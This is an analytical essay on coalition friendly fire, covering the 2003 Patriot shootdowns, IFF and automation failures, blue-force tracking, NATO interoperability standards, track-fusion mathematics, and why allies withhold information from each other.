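In a later account, Hawley instead attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars, so there was no object where the screens showed a missile. According to Ding, when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic-missile path. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched with its own seeker and locked on to the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

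The order to fire may also have been unintended. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a launch, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle meant only to prepare when he said, "Bring your launchers to ready". Making the launchers ready removed the last obstacle to automatic firing, and the first available launcher fired.

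Reporter Robert Riggs, who had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, gave a similar account in *Blue On Blue* (2004), partly from unnamed sources. He reported that the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The crew could have pressed a key to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the battery's missiles had launched before anyone checked. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not replay what the crews had seen.

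An Army briefing that Riggs cites reported the same problem with false tracks at a battery in Jordan before the invasion, and said that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's crew that they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. According to the pilot's father, the Army never told the aircrews that friendly aircraft were appearing on its screens as missiles.

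The missing information concerned a fault in one side's equipment, and it could be shared without disclosing a flight plan or a secret code. Forces may still hesitate to report such faults, because a list of a system's weaknesses is useful to an enemy and embarrassing to its owner. The sources on 2003 do not establish why the warning from Jordan went no further.

### Three shortfalls and a base rate

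Between August 2003 and June 2004, the Defense Science Board's task force reviewed Patriot's performance. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The task force then named three shortfalls behind the friendly fire.

The first was IFF. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. According to Government Executive, Army reviewers had found that some replies were missing in earlier tests because so many systems were querying the aircraft that some transponders became overloaded. Adding more interrogators could therefore make identification worse.

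The second shortfall was the lack of a shared air picture. People assumed that Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely exchanged their tracks and matched them up, but they lacked the links and software to do so. A battery could be "very much alone". The military had already begun trying to build a single air picture for all its forces.

The third problem was how the Army operated Patriot. Patriot's designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, so most of its operation was automatic, and instructors taught crews to trust the software. In Iraq, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while about 60 Patriot fire units engaged nine missiles. The task force put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to one.

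A rough calculation shows why that ratio matters. The two rates in it are illustrative, because no public source gives the real ones. Suppose that Patriot radars examine each sortie five times. In 1% of these looks the IFF check fails, and in 0.1% the flight profile happens to match that of a missile. If the two errors are independent, the expected number of false targets is

41,000 × 5 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 2.

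The computer mislabels a friendly aircraft as a missile only once in 100,000 looks. But the crews would still see about two false missile labels and nine correct ones, so about 19% of the labels would be wrong. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | False targets | Real missiles | Share of missile labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9 | 19% |
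| IFF fails in 5% of looks | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| IFF fails in 0.1% of looks | 0.2 | 9 | 2% |
| Tighter criteria: 0.01% of profiles match | 0.2 | 9 | 2% |
| All 60 units examine every sortie once | 25 | 9 | 73% |
| Heavy attack | 2 | 900 | 0.2% |

In a heavy attack, a crew that trusted every label the Patriot software gave would be right 998 times in 1,000. In Iraq, with the same software and the same error rate, that crew would be wrong almost one time in five. The Army had trained its crews to trust the software as much as a heavy attack would justify, which was too much for Iraq.

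Tightening the criteria tenfold helps as much as making IFF ten times more reliable. The owner needs only good intelligence about the enemy's missiles and no information from an ally. But tighter criteria could miss an unexpected type of missile, which is presumably why the programmers had made them so broad.

Hawley's 2007 review for the Army Research Laboratory counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which two were friendly fire. That is 18%, close to the 19% in the example, but the agreement is a coincidence, since other plausible rates would give very different answers. The formula describes only the Tornado's kind of accident, in which a real aircraft fails to answer and looks like a missile. If the F/A-18 was shot down because of interference between radars, that accident needs a separate calculation.

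The 18% figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 11 engagements, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, by including the F-16, although Patriot did not fire in that case. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties come to about one in 20,000. A pilot would care most about the rate per sortie, while a crew looking at a missile symbol needs something closer to the rate per engagement.

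The screens were wrong more often than the share of engagements suggests. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. Iraq launched few real missiles at the areas that Patriot protected. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* counts nine that Patriot destroyed and six that it did not engage because of where they would land. If there were 200 false tracks and 15 real missiles, 93% of the missile tracks were false. The crews must have rejected nearly all the false tracks, or many more aircraft would have been at risk.

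### Automation, identification or isolation?

Hawley attributes the shootdowns mainly to automation and the Army's trust in it. When Patriot entered service, official guidance was to avoid the automatic mode, because its rules could not handle ambiguous cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on that mode because it believed Patriot had beaten Iraq's Scud missiles, while it reduced its crews' training and experience. Operational tests had shown that the computer could misclassify tracks, but the results did not reach the training courses. Crews instead learned a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

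Hawley's explanation has an advantage over most accounts of the Black Hawk shootdown because he made it in advance. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence, and he recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot. This is his own recollection, and he had argued against the automatic mode for years. He writes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error that will occur but are very weak at predicting when or how many.

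In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software that it had written partly in response to the shootdowns. Simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent", as were the lost or badly matched tracks that lead to it. Hawley had warned before the test that the crews were completing their training without reaching the required performance. The test therefore cannot separate the effects of bad software from those of poor training, but it makes bad luck a less convincing explanation for the 2003 shootdowns.

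Ding traces the problem back to how the Army bought the software. Raytheon developed it in a fixed sequence, and soldiers could comment only near the end, when basic changes were too expensive. He doubts that more experienced crews would have prevented many accidents, because they would still have had little time to override the computer and little information to go on. His explanation fits the Tornado shootdown well, since testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. It fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because Ding accepts that designers would have had difficulty foreseeing interference between neighbouring radars. Soldiers found that fault by operating several batteries together, and a prompt warning from Jordan might have helped more than a better design process years earlier.

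Poor identification directly explains the Tornado shootdown, because the British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the aircraft being labeled a missile and the launch. It explains much less of the F/A-18 case, because even a perfect transponder on White's jet would not have replied from the false missile track's position. The F-16 pilot instead needed to know where the battery was.

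The isolated-battery explanation has a similar problem. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no data link, and the British board thought that a fuller picture would have helped. But the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was connected to its command centre and to other batteries, and those connections made the mistake more convincing. The next day, according to Riggs's sources, the same battery was out of contact with the centre when its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. It had the authority to fire, but its officers held back because they no longer trusted the computer.

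Agreement between radars is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Interference between two radars can produce false tracks on both at once, and then the second radar's report adds almost no evidence. The command centre's display added none either, because it repeated what the batteries had sent it. The crews may therefore have had only one independent source when they counted three.

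Of the three explanations, only automation applies to all the incidents. Crews or computers acted on a wrong automatic label in both shootdowns, and the third battery was reportedly running unattended. But the nine successful engagements were just as automated, so automation alone cannot be enough to cause an accident. The Tornado was lost through a combination of a broad rule, a silent transponder and an isolated crew, and removing any one of these would probably have prevented the loss.

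### What a human decision added

The Defense Science Board's main remedy for the third shortfall was more operator involvement and control. But soldiers had already taken part in the decision in both shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol of an anti-radiation missile, got no IFF reply and fired as the rules allowed. They had no information about the object that the computer lacked. A person who receives only the computer's label and has learned to believe it will act on that label, so involving them adds only a short delay. Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

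The British board thought that if the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the target really is a missile, and the rules and training of 2003 gave the crew no particular reason to wait.

The best evidence that people can help comes from another battery on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown. White had been flying with a second F/A-18, and about 100 miles to the south, that battery's screen also began showing the second aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, the officers there had an order to launch, but they were further from the apparent threat and had more time. They examined the flight data first and did not fire. The data came from the same system as the false label, but a soldier who sees that a "missile" is flying at an aircraft's speed has a reason to overrule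 the computer.

The standby order after the Tornado shootdown shows how an extra human step can fail. Commanders added a decision without giving the decision-maker any new information, and the officer who made that decision apparently did not realise that his order would cause a launch. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force went further and barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Iraq fired no more of them at the coalition, so the restriction did no visible harm.

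An analyst at the research organisation CNA (2018) argues that human control should cover the whole targeting process, with less weight on the final decision to fire. Drawing on recent American operations, he recommends making difficult judgements earlier, when people have time for them. For the Tornado, that would have meant narrowing the criteria for identifying a missile and planning the return route around the batteries before the war began. Both changes would have protected the aircraft even if its transponder failed and the Patriot crew trusted its screen.

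The base-rate arithmetic is the same for a neural network as for Patriot's fixed criteria. Learned models could make false agreement worse, because allies who train on similar data or buy the same base model may make the same mistakes. The evidence on boredom and rote drills is about people, so it applies only where a person supervises the machine. The battery at Karbala had no time to check the target's speed against its label. AI could do this in a fraction of a second, but only if its designers gave it the measurements as well as the label.

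Any such supervisor also has to know which of its instruments are working. The crew of ZG710 did not know that their IFF had failed. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch on the American cruiser Gettysburg took over in 2024 without knowing that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning.

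## Blue-force tracking and the search for one coalition picture, 2001–2017

The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 could not see the wider air picture. Many coalition ground commanders in Iraq knew more about where their own side was, because their vehicles carried a new system that showed friendly units on a digital map. The US Army had tried an early version in the Balkans before taking it to Afghanistan and Iraq. Over the next decade and a half, the United States and its allies tried to show all their forces on one shared map.

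### From the vehicle to the map

The US Army's tracker was part of a command system called Force XXI Battle Command Brigade and Below. *A Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), produced by the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation with the British Ministry of Defence, describes how it worked. A satellite-navigation receiver in each vehicle calculated its position. The vehicle's computer reported that position every 800 metres, or every five minutes if the vehicle had moved less. The report went through a communications satellite to a ground hub, where a server combined it with reports from other vehicles. The hub then sent the combined positions back through the satellite to every set, which displayed a symbol for each vehicle. A separate feed updated the maps at higher headquarters.

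An older version passed the reports by ground radio. The division with the most of those radio sets reached Iraq only after the invasion, so the invading forces mostly used the satellite version. The Army developed, built and fitted it in the 12 months before the war. Conatser and Grizio (2005), in *Force XXI Battle Command Brigade and Below-Blue Force Tracking (FBCB2-BFT)*, attribute that speed to mature technology, willing users, support from senior officers and available money.

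The invasion force received about 900 satellite sets. If all of them had been moving at 60 km/h, they would have sent about 19 reports a second, and the hub would have had to relay each report to every other set. Halving the reporting interval to 400 metres would have kept the map more current but doubled the traffic. William Wallace, the American corps commander in Iraq, later told Congress that satellite capacity was one reason he had so few sets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004).

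### What the map cannot show

A symbol marks where a vehicle was when it last reported. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h can be 5 km from its symbol if its latest report is five minutes old. Under the 800-metre rule, a working set would report every 48 seconds at that speed, so an error of 5 km requires a delayed or lost report. Such delays were common in 2003. Soldiers told the magazine that their own position updated within 10 to 15 seconds, but other units' positions took several minutes.

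| Friendly unit | Distance covered in 1 minute | Distance covered in 5 minutes | Area it could be in after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot patrol, 5 km/h | 80 m | 420 m | 0.5 km² |
| Vehicle, 60 km/h | 1 km | 5 km | 79 km² |
| Helicopter, 250 km/h | 4 km | 21 km | 1,360 km² |

A commander who wants to know which valley a battalion is in can tolerate an error of a few kilometres, but a gunner deciding whether to fire on one vehicle cannot. Because of this time lag, the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, a British parliamentary review from 2007, urged the Ministry of Defence to set a timetable for a proper target-identification system. A faster network would shrink the error, but the gunner would still have to work out which symbol, if any, corresponds to the object in the gunsight.

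On 25 March 2003, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another outside Basra and killed two soldiers. According to the board of inquiry, as summarised by Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), the crew had seen hot spots through their sight and taken them for enemy soldiers. Their map orientation, gun position indicator and laser rangefinder were all inaccurate. If they had plotted the target correctly, they would have seen that it was on the friendly side of a canal. Even with a perfect map of friendly positions, a gunner whose bearing is off by 5 degrees will place a target 2 km away about 175 metres from its true position.

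An accurate position can also cause harm if it is mistaken for the position of something else. In Afghanistan on 5 December 2001, an American air controller changed the batteries in his GPS receiver, apparently unaware that it would then display its own position instead of the target's. He passed those coordinates to a B-52 bomber, which dropped a satellite-guided bomb there. The bomb killed three Americans and at least five of their allies, according to *Air-to-Ground Fratricide Reduction Technology* (Larkin, 2005), a US Air Force officer's thesis.

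An empty spot on the map proves very little, because many friendly vehicles have no tracker. Suppose a gunner sees a vehicle where the map shows nothing, and would otherwise have thought it equally likely to be a friend or an enemy. If only one friendly vehicle in ten carries a tracker, the chance that this one is friendly falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

If nine in ten vehicles carry a working tracker, the chance falls to about 9%, provided the positions are up to date. A gunner who treats the two maps alike will be badly wrong on one of them, and the screen doesn't show which. An ally could report what share of its vehicles have working trackers without disclosing where any of them are.

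### American trackers and their allies in Iraq

Britain had promised its troops some means of telling friend from foe, and wanted equipment compatible with the Americans'. According to the Office of Force Transformation, it could buy a new system, lease a compatible one, or have American soldiers with trackers ride in British vehicles. British officials preferred the third option because it needed no training, but they doubted that Washington would agree. They leased 47 American sets instead, and US contractors fitted them in Kuwait in February and March 2003.

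The British contingent had 34,000 troops, so there was one set for about every 720 people. Most sets went to headquarters vehicles, to show roughly where the middle of each unit was. American divisions had sets down to company level, but among the British only the 7th Armoured Brigade had any below the level of a battlegroup, a force of several companies. There were far too few to show a tank crew where the next tank was, but enough for Wallace to see where the British were. "I saw the Marines to my right and the British to the southeast", he said in Nextgov's *Blue Force Tracking gains ground* (2004).

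The Americans had not connected all of their own forces either. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they used as many as nine tracking systems, which often could not exchange data. The Army's version ran partly on commercial satellites and had no provision for classified information. The Marines' version was secure but depended on line-of-sight relay towers, which fast-moving troops often outran. Pilots mostly learned by radio where friendly troops were.

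The worst American friendly-fire incident of the invasion involved one of these gaps. On 23 March, at Nasiriyah, a Marine air controller directed two A-10 aircraft to attack vehicles to the north, believing that no friendly unit was ahead of his own. The vehicles belonged to a company of Marines that had gone ahead. The attack lasted 15 minutes and may have killed as many as ten Marines. Showing the company's current position on the controller's screen or in the cockpits might have prevented it. A tracker helps prevent such attacks only if the attacker can see the position it reports. Larkin writes that the units attacked from the air during the invasion had apparently carried identification panels, trackers or both.

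In August 2003 the Pentagon ordered the Army and the Marines to merge their networks. The following summer the Air Force planned an experiment to send ground positions straight to cockpit displays, filtered so that pilots would see only the area around a target. Gebara (2006), an A-10 pilot, argues in *Beyond the Wild Blue-on-Blue* for sending ground positions to every combat aircraft over Link 16. He also warns that late, inaccurate or cluttered data may itself cause friendly fire. Allied aircraft would need Link 16 as well, and many lacked it. The American installation programme was already at least two years late.

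Gebara quotes an analyst, Daniel Goure, who counted more than 60 command systems in use during the invasion. Goure thought they stayed separate for organisational as well as technical reasons, because each had its own budget and managers with an interest in keeping it that way. The timing of the merger fits this explanation. The services had known about the problem for years but acted only after a war and an order from above, and no one could give the allies such an order.

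Britain kept using American trackers in Iraq after the invasion, as a ministerial answer in Hansard (2004) confirms. The Iraqi army tested a simplified, unclassified set that resembled the American one, according to the 1st Marine Division's *Marines Iraqis test push button 9 1 1 system for Iraqi convoys*. The American network had by then grown a great deal, and *Connected*, a US Army news article (Day, 2007), describes it as linking 140,000 American troops in Iraq. StrategyPage's *British Tracker Goes To War* (2009) reported that Britain had developed its own tracker, just as the Americans were about to deploy a new version of theirs. National systems let each ally choose its own equipment and timetable, but someone then has to build and maintain a translation between the systems.

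### Afghanistan and the NATO standard

NATO took the translation approach in Afghanistan. Its force tracking service passed American vehicle positions to the allies' command and tracking systems, and allied positions back to the Americans. Engineers were still testing it in May 2013, the twelfth year of the war. *CTSF Critical Link in the Development of NATO Software* (Landmann, 2013) describes a trial that linked a US Army laboratory in Texas with a NATO agency in The Hague, British and German laboratories, and an American test centre in Maryland.

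The service connected existing systems, so it could not add a vehicle that had no tracker, and it handled only positions. Engineers were working separately on a gap that made it hard for regional headquarters to pass other battlefield information to the force's joint command. The leader of the US Army team said the work was needed because of communication gaps between nations. His laboratory also assessed new software versions, since a link that worked with one version might fail with the next.

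NATO meant to replace such case-by-case arrangements with a standard. Under a NATO standardisation agreement, or STANAG, member states agree to implement a common specification. STANAG 5527, published as *Friendly Force Tracking Systems (FFTS) Interoperability* (2017), is intended to make information on friendly ground forces available throughout the alliance's command structure. Its stated benefits include a lower risk of friendly fire. But it covers ground forces and the headquarters that follow them, which leaves the gunner's problem largely unsolved.

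The allies had tried to solve that problem with a separate device, which lets one vehicle query another by radio before firing. Defense One reports that NATO issued a standard for it in 2000, that a device meeting the standard passed a test in 2001, and that the allies deferred the project in 2003 because the Pentagon proposed to assess other technologies first. In 2007 the Public Accounts Committee complained that Britain had waited six years for its allies to decide. It told the ministry either to reach agreement with them or to start a smaller national programme in the meantime. Waiting left British vehicles without the device, but going ahead risked buying one that was incompatible with American vehicles.

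Nine countries tested 16 identification technologies together in the American desert in September 2007. John Miller, the programme's American manager, was satisfied with how well the technologies identified targets. He said that work had only begun on moving the results quickly between nations, and that the barriers included policy as well as technology. The policy barriers were chiefly rules on releasing classified data.

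Adopting a standard does not guarantee that systems will work together. NATO still has no common way to measure whether they do, according to *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025). The alliance grades cooperation from 0 (forces cannot operate together) to 3 (forces are fully integrated), but members collect their data in different formats. Britain developed an assessment tool and then stopped for lack of resources, while the US Army built a different one.

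### How one object becomes two

Connecting more systems creates a new difficulty, because the same report can arrive by several routes. Suppose that an ally's sensor locates a vehicle with a typical error of 100 metres. The report reaches a headquarters once directly and once through a neighbouring network, and nothing marks the second copy as a repeat. The software treats the two as separate observations and averages them. For independent observations the typical error of the average is

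100 / √2 ≈ 71 metres.

If the report loops between networks until the software has counted it 100 times, the software calculates an error of 10 metres. The true error is still 100 metres, because averaging a number with itself changes nothing.

Such false confidence can make software show one vehicle as two. Software commonly matches two tracks to the same object by checking whether the distance between them is small compared with their stated errors. Suppose it accepts a match within three times the typical difference. Two independent tracks with correctly stated errors of 100 metres typically differ by 141 metres along any one direction, so the limit is 424 metres, and the software rejects about three true matches in a thousand. If each network has counted its own report 100 times and gives its error as 10 metres, the limit shrinks to 42 metres. The tracks are still as far apart as before,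 so the software rejects about 76% of true matches and shows a second vehicle that does not exist.

One remedy is to number every report at its source and discard repeats. This fails once a network has merged the report into its own track, because the original number no longer identifies the result. The numbers can also reveal which sensor made the observation, which an ally may want to hide.

Covariance intersection avoids both problems by assuming nothing about where the reports came from. Let two estimates of a position have squared errors A and B. Ordinary averaging gives a combined squared error C from

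1/C = 1/A + 1/B,

which is correct only if the errors are independent. Covariance intersection uses

1/C = w/A + (1 − w)/B,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, and it weights the two positions in the same proportions. Because the weights add up to one, two copies of a 100-metre report produce a 100-metre result, whatever the value of w. The combined estimate is never overconfident, provided that each input states its own error honestly.

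The method still benefits from reports that complement each other. Suppose one radar is accurate to 100 metres north–south but only 1,000 metres east–west, and a second radar is the other way round. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives an estimated error of 141 metres in both directions. Ordinary averaging would give just under 100 metres, which would be right if the radars were independent. The method therefore loses some accuracy when reports are independent, and it gains nothing from combining two independent reports with the same 100-metre accuracy. This loss may be worthwhile for allies, because they can combine tracks without explaining how they obtained them.

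Misaligned sensors also produce double tracks, even when no report has been duplicated. If a radar's north alignment is off by half a degree, it will place an aircraft 100 km away about 870 metres to one side. A clock that is two seconds wrong shifts an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second by another 500 metres. An ally's correctly aligned radar shows the same aircraft in its true position, so the software may display two tracks. If the friendly IFF reply attaches to only one of them, the other looks like an unknown aircraft flying beside a friendly one.

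Engineers correct such errors by having both radars track an aircraft at a known position, or by comparing many shared tracks and looking for a constant offset. Accepting looser matches instead could make the software merge a friendly aircraft with an enemy close behind it. Covariance intersection does not help here, because a misaligned radar that reports a small error is understating its actual error.

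### Measuring a single integrated air picture

The American military's goal was what it called a single integrated air picture, in which every aircraft has exactly one track, with the same identity on every screen. Engineers measure how close a network comes to this in several ways. In a small example, ten aircraft are flying. Ally A's screen shows ten tracks, but it misses one aircraft and shows another twice. Ally B's screen shows each aircraft once.

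| Measure | What it counts | Ally A | Ally B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Aircraft that have a track | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Ambiguity | Tracks per tracked aircraft | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Identification completeness | Tracked aircraft that have an identity label | 8 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Identification correctness | Labels that are right | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| Commonality | Aircraft that both allies show in the same way | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

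Other measures cover how accurate each position is and how long a track keeps the same number. A stable number matters because a controller may warn a crew about "track 412" just after the crew's computer has renumbered it.

Commonality is the measure closest to a common state. In the example, each ally identifies most aircraft correctly, yet they disagree about four out of ten, and testing either system alone would not reveal the disagreement. High commonality does not prove accuracy. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, two Patriot batteries and their command centre all reported the same nonexistent missile.

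Software already does most of this matching and averaging, so these errors carry over to AI systems with little change. A machine could handle stale reports better than a soldier by drawing a growing circle around each old position instead of a fixed symbol. This works only if every report includes its time and likely error. A model trained on its own side's reports, which are seconds old, may rely too heavily on an ally's reports that are minutes old.

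### Did tracking reduce friendly fire?

Friendly fire caused 24% of American battle deaths in 1991 and a smaller share in the 2003 invasion, though counts for 2003 vary. The preliminary count in Air & Space Forces Magazine was about 11% of 115 deaths. Gadsden and Outteridge list 19 friendly-fire deaths and 90 from enemy action, which makes 17%, and Larkin arrives at about 18%. If each death were an independent event, chance alone would produce a change as large as the one from 24% to 11% about once in 100 times, and a change as large as the one from 24% to 17% about once in four.

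Deaths are not independent, because one mistake can kill many people. Nine or ten of the 18 or more American deaths in Larkin's count occurred at Nasiriyah. Investigators could not establish whether American or Iraqi fire killed those Marines. If Iraqi fire killed all of them, Larkin's 18% drops to about 9%.

In Larkin's tables, American deaths from air attacks on friendly ground forces rose from 11 in 1991 to at least 15 in 2003, while deaths from all other friendly fire fell from 23 to three. One would expect this if trackers worked, because they were in ground vehicles but mostly absent from cockpits. But Larkin thinks his count of ground incidents for 2003 is probably incomplete, and the invasion involved fewer of the long-range tank battles that produced many of the 1991 mistakes. The pattern suggests that trackers helped, but it cannot show by how much.

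British researchers tried to allow for differences between wars by dividing the number of British incidents, including harmless ones, by the number of days that battalion-sized units spent in the field (Syms, 2008, *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts*). The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated as if incidents were independent.

| Operation | Unit-days | Incidents | Incidents per unit-day | Range |
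|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | 242 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.05–0.13 |
| Kuwait, 1991 | 87 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.14–0.36 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 637 | 46 | 0.07 | 0.05–0.10 |

The rate in 2003 was less than a third of the rate in 1991, a larger drop than chance would explain. But it was about the same as in the Falklands, where nobody had trackers, and close to the rate of about 0.1 in a sample from Normandy in 1944. Syms attributes much of the variation to the pace of fighting. The 1991 ground war was short and intense, while in 2003 the British largely took over from American units and faced a weaker enemy. He concludes that human error under stress matters more than technology. However, the whole British force had only 47 tracking sets in 2003, so that war was a poor test of tracking.

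A future war with 637 unit-days and the same underlying rate would produce about 46 incidents. If tracking halved the rate, the fall to 23 would probably be noticeable. A reduction of one fifth, to 37, would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, and a change in the pace of fighting could hide either reduction. Fatal incidents are even rarer. Britain had only four in the whole invasion.

Studies of the causes of friendly fire give moderate support to tracking. Gadsden and Outteridge report an analysis of ten incidents between 1991 and 2003 that found 200 contributing factors. Failures of communication and information accounted for 42, misidentification for 25 and equipment for five. Many of the communication failures concerned where friendly units were. On 30 March 2003, for example, British troops at a river crossing heard reports of an unidentified vessel and fired on a British landing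 craft, killing a Royal Marine. The craft's squadron had planned its patrol separately from the brigade. Either a tracker or a radio message could have corrected the troops' mistake.

British auditors had only slightly better evidence. The National Audit Office's *Combat Identification* (2002) reported that 12% of engagements in army exercises in 1995 would have hit friendly forces. The Ministry of Defence expected little improvement until digital systems arrived. It had hardly studied the risk in coalition operations, although it expected to fight most future wars with allies. The office's 2006 report, *Ministry of Defence progress in combat identification*, found mixed progress in speeding up the work.

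The Public Accounts Committee was harsher, finding that the ministry had delayed, deferred or changed more than half of its identification programmes in four years. In a reply reprinted by DefenceTalk, the ministry pointed to £3.8 billion of investment in projects with some identification component, and to progress in the air. Neither side offered a measure of whether fewer soldiers died, which spending and equipment deliveries do not show.

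The Office of Force Transformation had the best chance to find one, since its researchers interviewed about 50 people, including British and American officers who had used the trackers. They found that the trackers had made units more effective, but they left friendly fire out of the study because public data were unreliable, other data were classified, and some investigations were still open.

Friendly-fire incidents can also be rare because forces hold their fire. In Kosovo in 1999, according to the National Audit Office, British commanders allowed two types of air-defence missile to be fired only in self-defence because crews could not identify aircraft well enough. The Ministry of Defence estimated that its Rapier missiles would work at 25% of their capability under similar restrictions. Better tracking might let commanders relax such rules, which would strengthen air defence without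 reducing the number of friendly-fire incidents.

Allies define friendly fire differently, so their counts do not cover the same events. National definitions differ on whether the shooter must have meant to hit the target, whether neutral victims count and how serious the harm must be. The Public Accounts Committee asked the ministry how British rates compared with those of its partners. The ministry answered that the United States was the only one of its main partners to have caused any friendly-fire incidents since 1990, but it could not supply American figures.

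Near misses would provide many more cases, although Gadsden and Outteridge note that people who nearly shot a friend seldom report it. Instruments can record these events on both sides during exercises. Senior officers sometimes dismiss the results as artificial, and the researchers concede that soldiers may use an exercise to settle grudges from the bar the night before. Automated systems lack this motive, so joint exercises should predict their behaviour better than that of human crews, as long as the allies bring the same software they would use in war.

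## What allies keep secret from each other, and what it has cost

Allies often have good reasons not to bring their real software and settings to a joint exercise. An aircraft's identification code, a vehicle's position or a radar's blind spot is as useful to an enemy as to an ally's gunner, and a state cannot take back this information once it has shared it with an ally.

### The case for secrecy

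An IFF signal protects friendly aircraft only as long as the enemy cannot copy it. Suppose again that 900 friendly aircraft and 100 enemy aircraft cross ally A's sector. A fires on a contact if its sensor classifies the contact as hostile and A receives no valid IFF answer. The sensor misclassifies 10% of friends and 5% of enemies, and 99% of friends send a valid answer. The table shows what happens if the enemy obtains the codes.

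| Situation | Friends A fires on | Enemies A lets through |
|---|---|---|
| No IFF | 90 | 5 |
| IFF works and the codes are secret | 1 | 5 |
| Half of the enemies have the codes | 1 | 53 |
| All of the enemies have the codes | 1 | 100 |

If every enemy can answer an IFF challenge, A's defences stop none of them. A could get back to the result in the first row by ignoring IFF, but only if it knew about the leak.

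An enemy can also locate forces by the signals they use to identify themselves to their own side. Late in the Vietnam War, some American fighters carried a device called Combat Tree, which triggered the identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders of North Vietnamese MiGs and located the aircraft from the replies.

The American trackers in Iraq each displayed the positions that other vehicles had reported, so anyone who captured a working one could see much of the invasion force. Unlike a captured paper map, which goes out of date within hours, a tracker keeps updating until its owners notice the loss and cut it off.

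Each additional partner also adds people and computers that could leak a secret. If, for illustration, each state that holds a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% for two states, 18% for ten and 48% for NATO's 32 members. An enemy would look for the least careful member. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg recounts in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that American officials held back intelligence from South Vietnam because communist sympathisers in its forces might pass it to the enemy.

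They also worried that the intelligence would show their ally that Washington was planning operations that conflicted with the ally's priorities. Even a loyal ally may use shared intelligence for its own purposes. According to Lin-Greenberg, Turkey may have used intelligence it received for the fight against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria. Some allies leave, as Iran did after its 1979 revolution, when the new government kept the F-14 fighters that the United States had sold the country in the 1970s.

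These arguments are much stronger for some facts than for others, because secrets age at different speeds.

| Secret | How long it helps an enemy | What the owner can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft's position | Minutes | Change course |
| A daily IFF code | Until the next change | Change the code early |
| A submarine's patrol area | Weeks | Move the submarine |
| A target-recognition model | Until the owner replaces it | Retrain and reissue the model |
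| A weakness in a radar's design | Often years | Redesign it or work around it |

An ally about to fire mostly needs short-lived facts, such as positions, which there is the least reason to keep secret. Longer-lived secrets matter more when allies test their systems together beforehand.

### How a fact crosses from one ally to another

American officials mark classified information to show which countries may receive it. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", keeps it from every ally, while "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" lets Australia and Britain see it. An officer who wants to pass on a NOFORN fact generally needs permission from the organisation that produced it. The person choosing the marking has a reason to be strict, because they can lose their career for releasing too much but rarely face consequences for releasing too little.

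Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had struggled for years with over-classification in its space operations with allies, according to Defense Daily's *Classification Remains Barrier to DoD Space Information Sharing with Allies*. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, also lists cumbersome American release procedures among the causes of slow intelligence sharing with Australia and Japan.

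Separate networks enforce the markings. Secret American information travels on networks that normally only Americans can use, other states have their own, and a coalition usually sets up another for what its members agree to share. Information passes between two of these networks through a guard, a computer that checks each message. For an aircraft track, the guard reads the release marking, confirms that the message has the expected format, deletes fields the ally may not see, such as the name of the sensor, and sends on the rest. If a message fails a check, the guard blocks it or refers it to a person, and a ten-minute review leaves the track of a moving aircraft badly out of date.

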